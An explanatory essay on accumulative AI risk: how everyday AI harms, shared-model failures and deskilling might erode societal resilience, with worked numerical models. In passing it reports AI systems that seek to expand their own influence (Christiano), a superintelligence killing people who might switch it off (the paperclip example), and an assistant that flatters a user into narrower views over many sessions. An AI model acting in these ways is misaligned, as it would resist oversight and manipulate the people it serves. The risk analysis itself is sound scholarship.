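# How Widely Deployed AI Could Weaken Societal Resilience Through Accumulating Harms

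## What societal resilience means and how AI could weaken it

Artificial intelligence already causes harm in ordinary use, as when a chatbot gives someone bad advice, a hiring tool passes over good applicants, or a hospital's software misreads a scan. The AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, held more than a thousand entries when Grey and Segerie surveyed the field in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Most analyses of catastrophic AI risk focus on *decisive risk*, in which one abrupt, large event, such as an engineered pandemic, would cause catastrophe by itself. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued for a different possibility, *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller harms build up and interact, wearing away a society's resilience until the society collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

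### The four parts of resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on guidance from more than 100 experts, defines societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. The US Department of Homeland Security used nearly the same four verbs in 2010, as Lewis and Petit note in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, their work on power, water and transport networks.

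A hospital that loses its software for two days illustrates resisting, absorbing, recovering and adapting. The hospital resists by testing updates before installing them, which makes an outage less likely or less severe. It absorbs an outage by keeping vital work going. Nurses chart on paper, staff carry blood results by hand, and surgeons postpone hip replacements so that emergencies can go ahead. Recovering takes longer than the two days because staff must enter the paper notes into the system and the postponed patients still need their operations. The hospital adapts by changing its practices before the next outage, perhaps by printing a patient list every morning or rehearsing a day without computers.

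These parts overlap, but they can also conflict. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between preserving a system as it is and changing it. A hospital that restores exactly the same software within 48 hours has recovered well but may not have adapted at all.

Something like the hospital example happened across Ireland in May 2021, when criminals attacked the public health service with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The service switched off all its IT systems, which served about 4,000 sites including 54 acute hospitals, and recovery took more than four months. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, ran focus groups with 36 of its staff. Radiotherapy had stopped, and at first staff could not look up which patients to warn. Backups held only one or two weeks of basic patient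 data. People improvised with personal phones, Gmail accounts and carbon paper, and clinicians rebuilt some radiotherapy treatments from memory. Many staff had never kept paper records, so more experienced colleagues had to teach them. Services that still ran on paper were hardly affected; one participant called the impact "negligible".

This attack did not involve AI. The hardest-hit services were acute and maternity care, where a missing record matters within the hour, so the kind of care explains part of the difference between services. Moore and colleagues conclude that a resilient workforce made up for a system that had little resilience of its own. Participants described the strain on staff as worse than the cumulative effect of the pandemic, and one said that sick leave had "gone through the roof". A second attack that autumn would presumably have hit a more tired workforce.

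Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that resilience is always resilience *to* something. A country with good flood defences may be unprepared for a cyberattack. They also warn that "resilience" is becoming a buzzword. Technology companies use it in promotional material, and using it loosely can shift responsibility from those who deploy a risky product to those who must "adjust" to it.

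### How a society grows fragile while no hazard grows

Disaster researchers divide risk into parts. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, describes a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or activity that may cause harm. *Exposure* is the situation of people and assets that stand in its way. *Vulnerability* covers the characteristics that make them more susceptible to it. In Ireland the hazard was the ransomware, the exposure was every service on the network, and the vulnerability included a workforce that had never used paper. (Computer security uses "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* follows that usage. The broader sense is the one that matters for accumulative risk.)

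A rough formula shows why the division is useful:

expected loss per year = shocks per year × services exposed × share of each service's work that a shock stops

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has one serious software outage every five years, or 0.2 a year. Ten services rely on the software, and an outage stops a tenth of their work. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.2 service-outages a year. A decade later, 40 services rely on the software, and an outage stops half of the services' work because few people remember the manual procedure. The expected loss is now 0.2 × 40 × 0.5 = 4, twenty times as much, although outages are no more frequent. Even if better engineering had halved the number of outages, the loss would have grown tenfold. Fewer outages might also increase the share of work each one stops, since staff would get less practice at working without the software.

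Simons and colleagues describe how AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, could change these quantities when companies deploy them. They argue conceptually that as such a product spreads, it exposes more of society to its failures, and dependence on it becomes part of the conditions in which later failures occur. Their case study assesses Microsoft's public documents, which can show what the company offers its customers but not whether those customers have become more fragile.

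Hospitals provide evidence that technology can create vulnerability. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 316 reported harms to patients, 132 from 59 published studies and the rest from Reddit posts. One at-risk group, which included people with strokes or major trauma, needed urgent treatment and would be at risk in any disruption. Another, which included people with cancer or diabetes, was at risk because their care depended on digital systems and their condition could also decline quickly. That dependence results from how hospitals now deliver care. However, counts of reported harms don't show how common such harms are, or whether the same patients would have fared better in a hospital that had never computerised.

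PreventionWeb also distinguishes *extensive* risk, which comes from frequent, low-severity events, from *intensive* risk, which comes from rare, high-severity events. The two often have separate budgets and experts. The idea of accumulative risk implies that they are connected, in that frequent small harms can make a rare large one more damaging.

### Cascades, common causes and slow erosion

A *cascade* is a chain in which one failure causes others. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), quoted in CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, define it as a disruption in one infrastructure that causes a component in a second to fail, which then disrupts the second infrastructure. Dependencies between infrastructures can also delay recovery. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road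 and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work.

In a *common-cause failure*, several things fail at once from one shared source, without any of them causing the others to fail. That last condition, which IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* gives in the wording of an international standard, distinguishes it from a cascade. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, for example, began with a faulty update to widely used security software. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports downtime at 759 hospitals. Their systems went down because they ran the same software, not because other hospitals' systems had failed.

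The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, notes that backups are less effective when they can fail from the same cause as the main system. Two independent systems that each fail one day in a hundred will fail together about one day in ten thousand. If both depend on the same AI model and fail only when it fails, they will fail together one day in a hundred, so the second system adds no protection.

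Slow erosion involves no failure that anyone would log. People practise a skill less, an office stops checking things it used to check, or a supplier of older equipment closes, and everything still works. The loss shows only when a shock arrives and the response is worse than it would have been ten years earlier. A firebreak between systems can stop a cascade, but neither a firebreak nor a second supplier restores a forgotten skill.

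### Three routes from AI to lower resilience

The evidence on AI concerns three routes by which everyday use might lower resilience: dependence, correlated failure and institutional erosion.

*Dependence* on an AI system means that people can no longer do a task adequately, or in time, without it. Heavy use alone is not dependence, since an accountant who uses a calculator all day can probably still add. Dependence often comes through *deskilling*, the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Hospitals faced a similar problem before AI. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a survey of surgical residents at a trauma centre after a ransomware attack. Residents who were competent with digital processes had trouble adapting to manual ones. The hospital coped partly because it still employed senior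 surgeons who could teach them, though this took the surgeons extra effort.

*Correlated failure* means that many organisations go wrong together. It is more likely under *monoculture*, the reliance of many users or organisations on the same or very similar AI models or suppliers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated instead of staying isolated. Simons and colleagues give a reason to expect this even inside one organisation. People in a group bring different knowledge and temperaments, and the resulting friction helps them notice problems and correct course, but a swarm of AI agents may lack that friction.

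*Institutional erosion* is a lasting decline in an institution's ability to do its job or keep the public's trust. For example, a court or scientific journal might receive more machine-written submissions than it can handle, or a regulator might lose the staff who understood what it regulates. Grey and Segerie classify such effects as systemic risks, a term with a different meaning in European Union law, and stress that they can occur without any single AI system behaving badly.

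The three can make one another worse. Suppose all five hospitals in a city buy the same AI model for reading brain scans. The model works well, and after some years the younger radiologists seldom read a scan unaided. Then an update makes the model miss a certain kind of bleed. All five hospitals start missing it in the same week, so a second opinion from another hospital doesn't help, and few of the radiologists have enough practice to catch the error themselves. The city's patient-safety office could still spot the pattern, but it has cut its staff, receives far too many incident reports, and now uses AI to summarise them. An error that one sceptical doctor might once have caught in a day lasts for months. Each step in this hypothetical example is plausible, but the example is not evidence for any of them.

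AI may also strengthen resilience. Bengio and colleagues describe AI tools that find software flaws before attackers do, including Google's Big Sleep agent, which reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. They also cite evidence that AI could make disaster forecasting, monitoring and response faster and more accurate. The same capabilities help attackers, however, and there is limited evidence on how AI-assisted attack and defense interact. A hospital may be right to accept somewhat worse care when its software fails if that software improves care on every normal day. AI could therefore create particular weaknesses without lowering resilience on balance.

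### Two ways of analysing the risk

A *catastrophe-centred model* starts from specified disasters and assesses how likely an AI system is to cause each. Sienicki and Sienicki set out one such path, in which a hazardous process involving AI has serious effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. They also sketch a slower path, in which people hand over authority to AI and gradually lose their influence and the means of regaining it. That path needs no disaster to set it off. Accumulative analysis also describes a gradual start, but it includes a triggering event at the end.

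| | Catastrophe-centred model | Accumulative analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | An AI system and a specified disaster | A society's connected systems and the many AI tools in use within them |
| Time scale | Mostly the run-up to one event and its aftermath | Years or decades of ordinary use |
| Role of the trigger | The main cause of the damage | A shock, perhaps a modest one, that turns existing weakness into breakdown |
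| What analysts measure | The system's dangerous capabilities; the likelihood and severity of the disaster | Skills without AI, variety of suppliers, recovery times, the condition of institutions |
| What counts as prevention | Testing, safeguards and limits on access that stop the event | Practised skills, real alternatives, spare capacity and early repair |

The columns describe tendencies, and some work belongs in both. Gandhi and colleagues start from specific dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, but propose measuring the society that would suffer them. They sort its features into vulnerability, *coping capacity* (what helps in the immediate aftermath) and *adaptive capacity* (what reduces the risk over the longer term). When they tried this on Australia with public data, the main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Without an agreed level of adequate resilience,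 or scores for other countries, they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough. Their framework also measures resilience at one point in time, whereas showing that it is eroding would require repeating the same measurement over years.

### The three claims to test

The accumulative argument claims that a harm exists, that harms compound, and that the compounding lowers resilience. People who find one of these claims convincing easily come to accept the others. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path.

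To show that a harm exists, researchers need to compare people or organisations that use AI with similar ones that do not, or compare the same ones before and after they start using it. This claim is the easiest of the three to test, but many harms can exist without any wider consequence.

Harms compound when their combined impact is greater than the sum of their separate impacts. Suppose errors in reading scans cause ten missed diagnoses a year and errors in scheduling cause another ten, for a total of twenty. If the scheduling errors also take up the time in which doctors used to double-check scans, the total might rise to thirty, with the extra ten due to compounding. PreventionWeb's definition of *compound risk* uses the same test. One harm might also compound another by making it more likely or harder to notice.

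Lower resilience means that a comparable shock now does more damage than it used to, or that recovery takes longer, because of the compounded harms. This is the hardest claim to establish because large shocks are rare and seldom alike, and much else changes between them. It can also be false even if the first two claims are true, because harm can prompt repair. After the Irish attack, for example, one focus-group participant said that the team now always keeps a copy of the patient's chart to hand.

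## The argument that small AI harms can add up to catastrophe

Evidence for all three claims would show that AI makes a society more fragile, but a fragile society can last a long time and recover from a bad shock. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defends the stronger conclusion that ordinary harms from AI could build up until civilisation collapses for good. Her paper is a philosophical argument illustrated by a scenario, so it can show that a path to catastrophe makes sense and what would have to happen along the way, but not how likely that path is.

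### Two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh defines an *existential risk* as the potential for human extinction or for an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns *superintelligence*, AI that surpasses human abilities. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain usable material. Kasirzadeh argues that such stories are based on the *decisive hypothesis*, the view that existential risk from superintelligence comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or unrecoverable decline.

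She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as explicitly supporting this view. Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only when added together. In his account, a true existential catastrophe has to be the decisive moment of human history, the point at which humanity failed.

Kasirzadeh's alternative, the *accumulative hypothesis*, is that smaller harms could build up until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

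Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than these definitions suggest. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also ends with a single event after which recovery is impossible, and that event could count as Ord's point of failure. They differ on what explains the catastrophe. If a society falls to a shock it would once have survived, studying only the shock will miss most of what went wrong. Ord has contrasted nuclear weapons, which threaten sudden catastrophe, with climate change, which builds up from everyone's small choices. Kasirzadeh cites that passage and remarks that the point had not been made about existential risk from AI.

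She also wants to bring together researchers who worry about extinction and those who worry about biased or intrusive AI, since the two groups tend to treat their subjects as separate. In a 2023 interview, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. But if the accumulative hypothesis is right, the harms Gebru studies could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

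### Earlier versions of the idea

Several writers had already argued that the search for a single disaster was too narrow. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, pointed out that an event able to kill everyone would be enough to cause the worst outcome, but that slower or more indirect routes could also lead there, such as failing institutions or widespread distrust of authorities. They called these "boring apocalypses". They suggested that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda might damage international cooperation so badly that states could no longer deal with other dangers, such as climate change or engineered organisms. They also warned about simple technical fixes, because a government that pays for AI safety research might believe it has dealt with the problem and change nothing else.

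Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system malfunctioning. Often a different person or system in the same situation would have caused a similar harm. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

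Their best example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit, and a better vision system would not have removed either pressure.

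A month later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a two-part failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the second, training produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and these can cause sudden breakdowns. This combination of slow decline and sudden failure resembles the accumulative hypothesis, but Kasirzadeh's argument does not need any AI system to seek influence or anything else.

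### From a small disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh adds an account of the steps between small harms and catastrophe. She draws it from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another.

1. **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong in one place. A model contains a software bug, for example, or someone corrupts the data on which it was trained.
2. **Propagation.** The disturbance travels along existing connections, as when one trading error sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.
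3. **Amplification.** The damage grows as it spreads. One AI system may build on another's faulty output, or the disturbance may come back round to where it started and make the original problem worse.
4. **Transition.** Past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

Power grids and financial markets give real examples of the first three steps. The fourth is harder to support because the research on thresholds that Kasirzadeh cites includes work on the Earth's climate, and it applies to a whole society only by analogy.

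Harms accumulate only if disturbances have lasting effects, and the four steps do not require this, since they could all happen in an afternoon. Kasirzadeh argues that as the effects of many AI systems build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to existing problems than to fade. She looks for this pattern in the economy, politics and the military. In one political example, a government increases its surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, a cycle that weakens democratic institutions.

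She says the decisive and accumulative paths differ in three ways. The decisive path starts from one superintelligent system, while the accumulative path starts from many AI systems that each cause local trouble. A superintelligence would have access to nearly everything, so its effects would spread everywhere quickly, whereas ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters, such as banks or the news media, and trouble spreads selectively between them. Finally, the decisive path accelerates in one direction from the start, while the accumulative path is uneven, which she draws as a zigzag line with partial recoveries along a rising trend of disruption.

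### The world of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

Early in the scenario, nothing has collapsed, but fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is genuine. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly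 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that efforts to restore order fail. Faults in AI systems that hardly mattered in calm conditions become serious in the chaos and spread to healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

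The scenario shows well how harms could compound. For example, disinformation does not damage a power grid, but it could make a blackout last longer or lead to a riot. The scenario is less useful for illustrating accumulated weakness, because its shock is too large. Kasirzadeh writes in her introduction that "a modest perturbation" could bring down society's systems once they are fragile enough. But simultaneous blackouts on three continents would probably kill a great many people even in a society that had never used AI, since water supplies, hospitals and food distribution all need electricity. To show what the earlier harms contributed, a scenario would have to compare how the same shock affects a society with and without them. For example, a country might handle a regional blackout in three days in 2025, while the same kind of blackout brings down its government in 2040.

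One could reply that the attack is itself a product of the build-up. Kasirzadeh calls it a culmination of escalating threats to digital security, so AI would have increased both the number of shocks and the damage from each. That is a reasonable worry, but analysts who start from specified disasters already study AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and they would not need the accumulative hypothesis to include this one. Some of the background harms are also large on their own. A laboratory that makes a deadlier pathogen could cause a catastrophe without any of the other harms in MISTER.

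### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes another slow route to existential catastrophe, in which there is no trigger and nothing has to break. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century.

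If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to use it, and they will need people less. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens.

The obvious remedies can shift the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion.

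The result might be *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay wealthy but have less and less influence over the economy and government. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in extinction.

This end state differs from collapse because the systems keep working. The economy might grow quickly, crime might fall, and public services might be more efficient than ever. Such a society could even be very resilient in the ordinary sense. Machines could repair the power grid after a storm just as fast even if most of the electricity went to data centres. Kulveit and colleagues treat the possibility of collapse as a safeguard that people have had until now. Systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down because they depended on people.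 AI might remove that safeguard by letting systems run without them.

The two paths would produce different evidence. Longer recoveries after outages would point towards Kasirzadeh's path, while a fall in workers' share of income would point towards disempowerment, even if every outage ended within an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless puts both under one heading, "gradual loss of control". It defines the category by weakening resilience and a critical event, as Kasirzadeh does, but illustrates it with people who lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford to survive, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account. The two paths share some early stages, and a society might start on one and finish on the other. But an automated state that ran smoothly without its citizens would be an example of disempowerment without collapse.

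### A narrower use of "accumulative"

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use Kasirzadeh's word "accumulative" for risks on a much smaller scale, which develop through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of interactions between users and AI.

Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited content. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers reassurance that fits them better and better, which makes other views harder for the person to consider. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. They call this blind spot "trajectory neglect".

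Li and colleagues use social media as a guide to what might happen. A feed can consist entirely of acceptable posts and still show someone only a narrow range of opinion. They cite a study by Brady and colleagues, which found that users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Beyens and colleagues found that social media use was associated with better mood for some adolescents, worse mood for others, and little or no difference for the rest, so an average across all of them would hide the ones who were doing badly. Li and colleagues say these studies suggest what to measure in chatbots but do not prove that chatbots have the same effects.

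They cite Kasirzadeh and allow that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe, but their definition includes neither a trigger nor a collapse. Evidence that months of AI use leave some people lonelier or less willing to hear other views would help show that a harm exists, but would have little bearing on whether their country could cope with a blackout.

### Would people repair the damage?

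One objection to the stronger argument is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered each time. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected than any earlier one. Covid-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life everywhere.

The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's case seems to be the step from a global shock to a permanent collapse. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread across the world, but poor evidence that the world could not recover, since it mostly did. Connections between countries also carry food, spare parts and engineers to places in trouble. That help would fail if every region collapsed together and did not recover, as a permanent collapse would require, but Kasirzadeh gives no detailed reason to expect this.

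She briefly mentions a weaker version, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk". In this version, the damage need not be permanent. AI's smaller harms only have to leave a society open to a disaster it would once have withstood, even if the survivors rebuild within a generation. This is much easier to defend. It is also easier to study, because researchers can measure whether hospitals, courts and markets are coping better or worse with trouble, but not whether a civilisation would ever recover.

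Even the weaker version of the argument requires damage to build up faster than people repair it. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that this would happen without resistance, and criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing only feedback that makes things worse, as if people would look on while their society declined. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also suggests that the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb job losses better than the United States. People might even react before the most powerful AI arrives, because they expect it.

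The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's zigzag line allows for local recoveries, and she describes a point at which the feedback that contains the damage is no longer enough. Kulveit and colleagues address whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that AI-assisted surveillance could let a state stop protests before they had any effect. Still, neither paper says much about how resistance would develop or when it would succeed.

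Resistance also doesn't necessarily repair the harm that provoked it. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He expects AI to produce hostile political blocs and perhaps violence, and a country divided in this way might be less able to handle a blackout than a passive one. If he is right, a smooth slide into catastrophe is less likely, but society is not much safer.

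The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more hopeful reason to expect repair in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of useful products through the economy. They argue that this spread is slow because organisations have to change their routines, training and rules, and that it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work around them. If AI spreads in the same way, institutions will have time to discover its faults and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor still take gradual harms such as inequality and loss of trust seriously, and they favour policies that build resilience.

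So the disagreement with Kasirzadeh is about whether institutions would use the time well. A hospital that introduces an AI tool over ten years can use that time to train its staff for outages, but the staff can also forget how to work without the tool. Slow adoption helps if someone is watching for this loss of skill and has a reason to act. The Uber engineers had plenty of information about their car's brakes, but the incentives stopped them from using it. Employees can also start relying on a chatbot long before their employer has written any rules about it, so slow official adoption may not slow dependence very much.

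### Why there might be no warning

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a further reason why institutions might fail to respond. She is replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025). Their paper, *AI Survival Stories*, analyses a two-premise argument for doom. The premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must have failed, and each way it could fail is a "survival story". In one story, AI hits a *technical plateau*, a limit beyond which it does not become more capable. In another, it hits a *cultural plateau* when people ban dangerous AI, most plausibly after a serious accident frightens them.

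Vredenburgh argues that these stories offer less protection against accumulative risk, which she usually calls "aggregative". A technical plateau would stop future systems from becoming more powerful, but the accumulative danger comes from the widespread use of AI across many institutions. If progress stopped tomorrow, banks, hospitals and ministries would still have the systems they already use, and more organisations could adopt them. This seems right, and it follows almost directly from the definition. It shows that a limit on capability would not be enough to rule out a collapse, though not that today's systems are dangerous enough to cause one.

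More surprisingly, she argues that a society that copes well with minor accidents may get no warning that it is becoming fragile. For example, banks spent years reducing their cash reserves before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the shortage caused no failure that might have led to stricter rules. The system absorbed small shocks until reserves were low enough for a large one to bring it down.

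Vredenburgh claims this only for some accumulative risks. Others can give clear warning, as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage did for shared software. The financial crisis did enormous damage, but regulators learned from it, and central banks made stress tests an important tool for finding such weaknesses. That outcome fits the weaker, catastrophic version of the hypothesis better than the existential one.

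Careful decision-makers might not stop the build-up either. The *precautionary principle* is, roughly, that one should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that what it recommends depends on how many decisions one considers at once. A single hospital's decision to buy an AI system adds almost nothing to the risk of a social collapse and may save lives, but all such decisions together might be too dangerous. Someone who applied the principle to each purchase separately could therefore approve every one. The principle doesn't specify how many decisions to consider together, and she doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have handled climate change.

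### Can the hypothesis fail a test?

If a catastrophe may come without warning, the hypothesis is also hard to check. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, since nobody could track thousands of small disruptions and forecast their joint effect. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because people can use a model that includes AI's interactions with real institutions to work out what to monitor. The paperclip story is simple and elegant but ignores those interactions. She also hopes that computer simulations will refine the hypothesis.

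This answers the charge that the model is useless, but not the worry about testing it, because a more realistic description of society can be harder to test than a simple one. Kasirzadeh also leaves several important quantities unspecified, mainly the threshold. She lists factors that should inform it, such as historical precedent and expert judgement, but puts its value outside the scope of her paper. The time axis of her diagram has no units, so the collapse might come in five years or a hundred. She also acknowledges uncertainty about how different kinds of feedback interact.

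With so much unspecified, the hypothesis can fit almost any history. A decade of repair may be one of the partial recoveries in the zigzag, and a society that never collapses may never have reached the threshold. Liu and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating existential risk as a product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, much like the earlier formula for expected loss, so any added vulnerability raises the risk. If there is a threshold, added vulnerability might have no noticeable effect for years and then matter enormously. Mathematical models can help show which account is closer to the truth.

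Kasirzadeh concludes that the accumulative hypothesis is not inherently less plausible than the decisive one. This is a modest claim, because it compares the two hypotheses without estimating the probability of either. A reader who finds the paperclip story far-fetched could accept the claim without being worried.

Researchers can test a more limited prediction without knowing where the threshold is. If AI is wearing down resilience, places that rely on it more heavily should cope worse with similar shocks, and the difference should grow as reliance deepens. For example, hospitals that had used AI for ten years would handle a week without software worse than similar hospitals that had used it for two. If they handled it just as well or better, that would count against the hypothesis.

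## Mathematical models of shared failure, slow recovery and lost knowledge

A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they are true. Modeling the accumulative hypothesis is still useful because the hypothesis doesn't specify its threshold, and a modeler has to explain where the threshold comes from. Two examples use invented numbers and simple arithmetic. One shows how failures can cluster, and the other shows how damage can build up when repair is slow.

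### Ten services that fail together

Suppose a city relies on ten services, such as ambulance dispatch, card payments and hospital records, and each fails on 1% of days. The city copes with a few failures at once but is in serious trouble if five or more services fail on the same day. If the failures are independent, the chance of such a day is

P(five or more) = sum over k = 5 to 10 of C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k) ≈ 0.000000024

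where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k services out of ten. That is about 2.4 days in 100 million, or one day in more than 100,000 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's failures have a shared cause, perhaps an AI model that all ten use, and that this cause always stops all ten. Each service still fails on 1% of days, 0.1% because of the shared cause and about 0.9% because of separate causes. But all ten fail together on one day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years.

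| | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Days with five or more failures | About 2.4 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Serious days become about 40,000 times as common, although the average number of failures stays the same. Days with at least one failure become slightly rarer, because shared failures happen on the same day. An official who tracked only how often something broke would think the city had become slightly safer.

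The result holds even if few failures have a shared cause. If only one failure in a hundred did, all ten services would still fail together about once in 27 years. The result depends much more on how many services the shared cause stops. If it stopped only four of the ten, a serious day would occur only when at least one of the other six also failed for an unrelated reason, which would happen about once in 47 years.

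Calculating the figures for a real city would require knowing which services run on which AI models, which of those services have a working alternative, and what caused past outages. Researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, but two models that get the same test question wrong won't necessarily stop working at the same time.

### Damage that builds up between shocks

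The ten services start afresh every morning, so nothing accumulates. To represent accumulation, let D be a society's *capacity deficit*, a single number for all its unfilled posts, forgotten procedures and untested backups. Each year people repair a share r of the deficit, and new harms add an amount s:

D(next year) = (1 − r) × D + s

The deficit settles where repairs equal new harm, at D = s/r. With s = 2 and r = 0.2, it settles at 10. If the repair rate r falls to 0.05, it settles at 40, even though new harms arrive no faster. Suppose the society collapses when the deficit reaches 50. A shock that adds 15 would cause collapse at the lower repair rate, by raising the deficit to 55, but would raise it only to 25 at the original rate.

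After the repair rate falls, the deficit takes 35 years to grow from 10 to 35, the level at which this shock becomes fatal. Until then, the society would survive the shock each time, which might look like evidence that cutting repairs had done no harm.

If new harms rose from 2 to 8 a year while repair stayed at 0.2, the deficit would also reach 40. But the society would recover from shocks just as quickly as before, undoing half the extra damage in about three years, compared with more than 13 years at the lower repair rate. Recovery times can therefore show that repair has slowed, but harm can build up without changing them.

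Resilience can fall in this model even though harms only add up and don't make each other worse. Compounding would lower it further, especially when repair is slow. If each unit of deficit caused an extra 0.03 units of harm a year, the deficit would settle at about 12 instead of 10 at the higher repair rate. At the lower rate, it would head toward 100 instead of 40, and the society would collapse without any shock.

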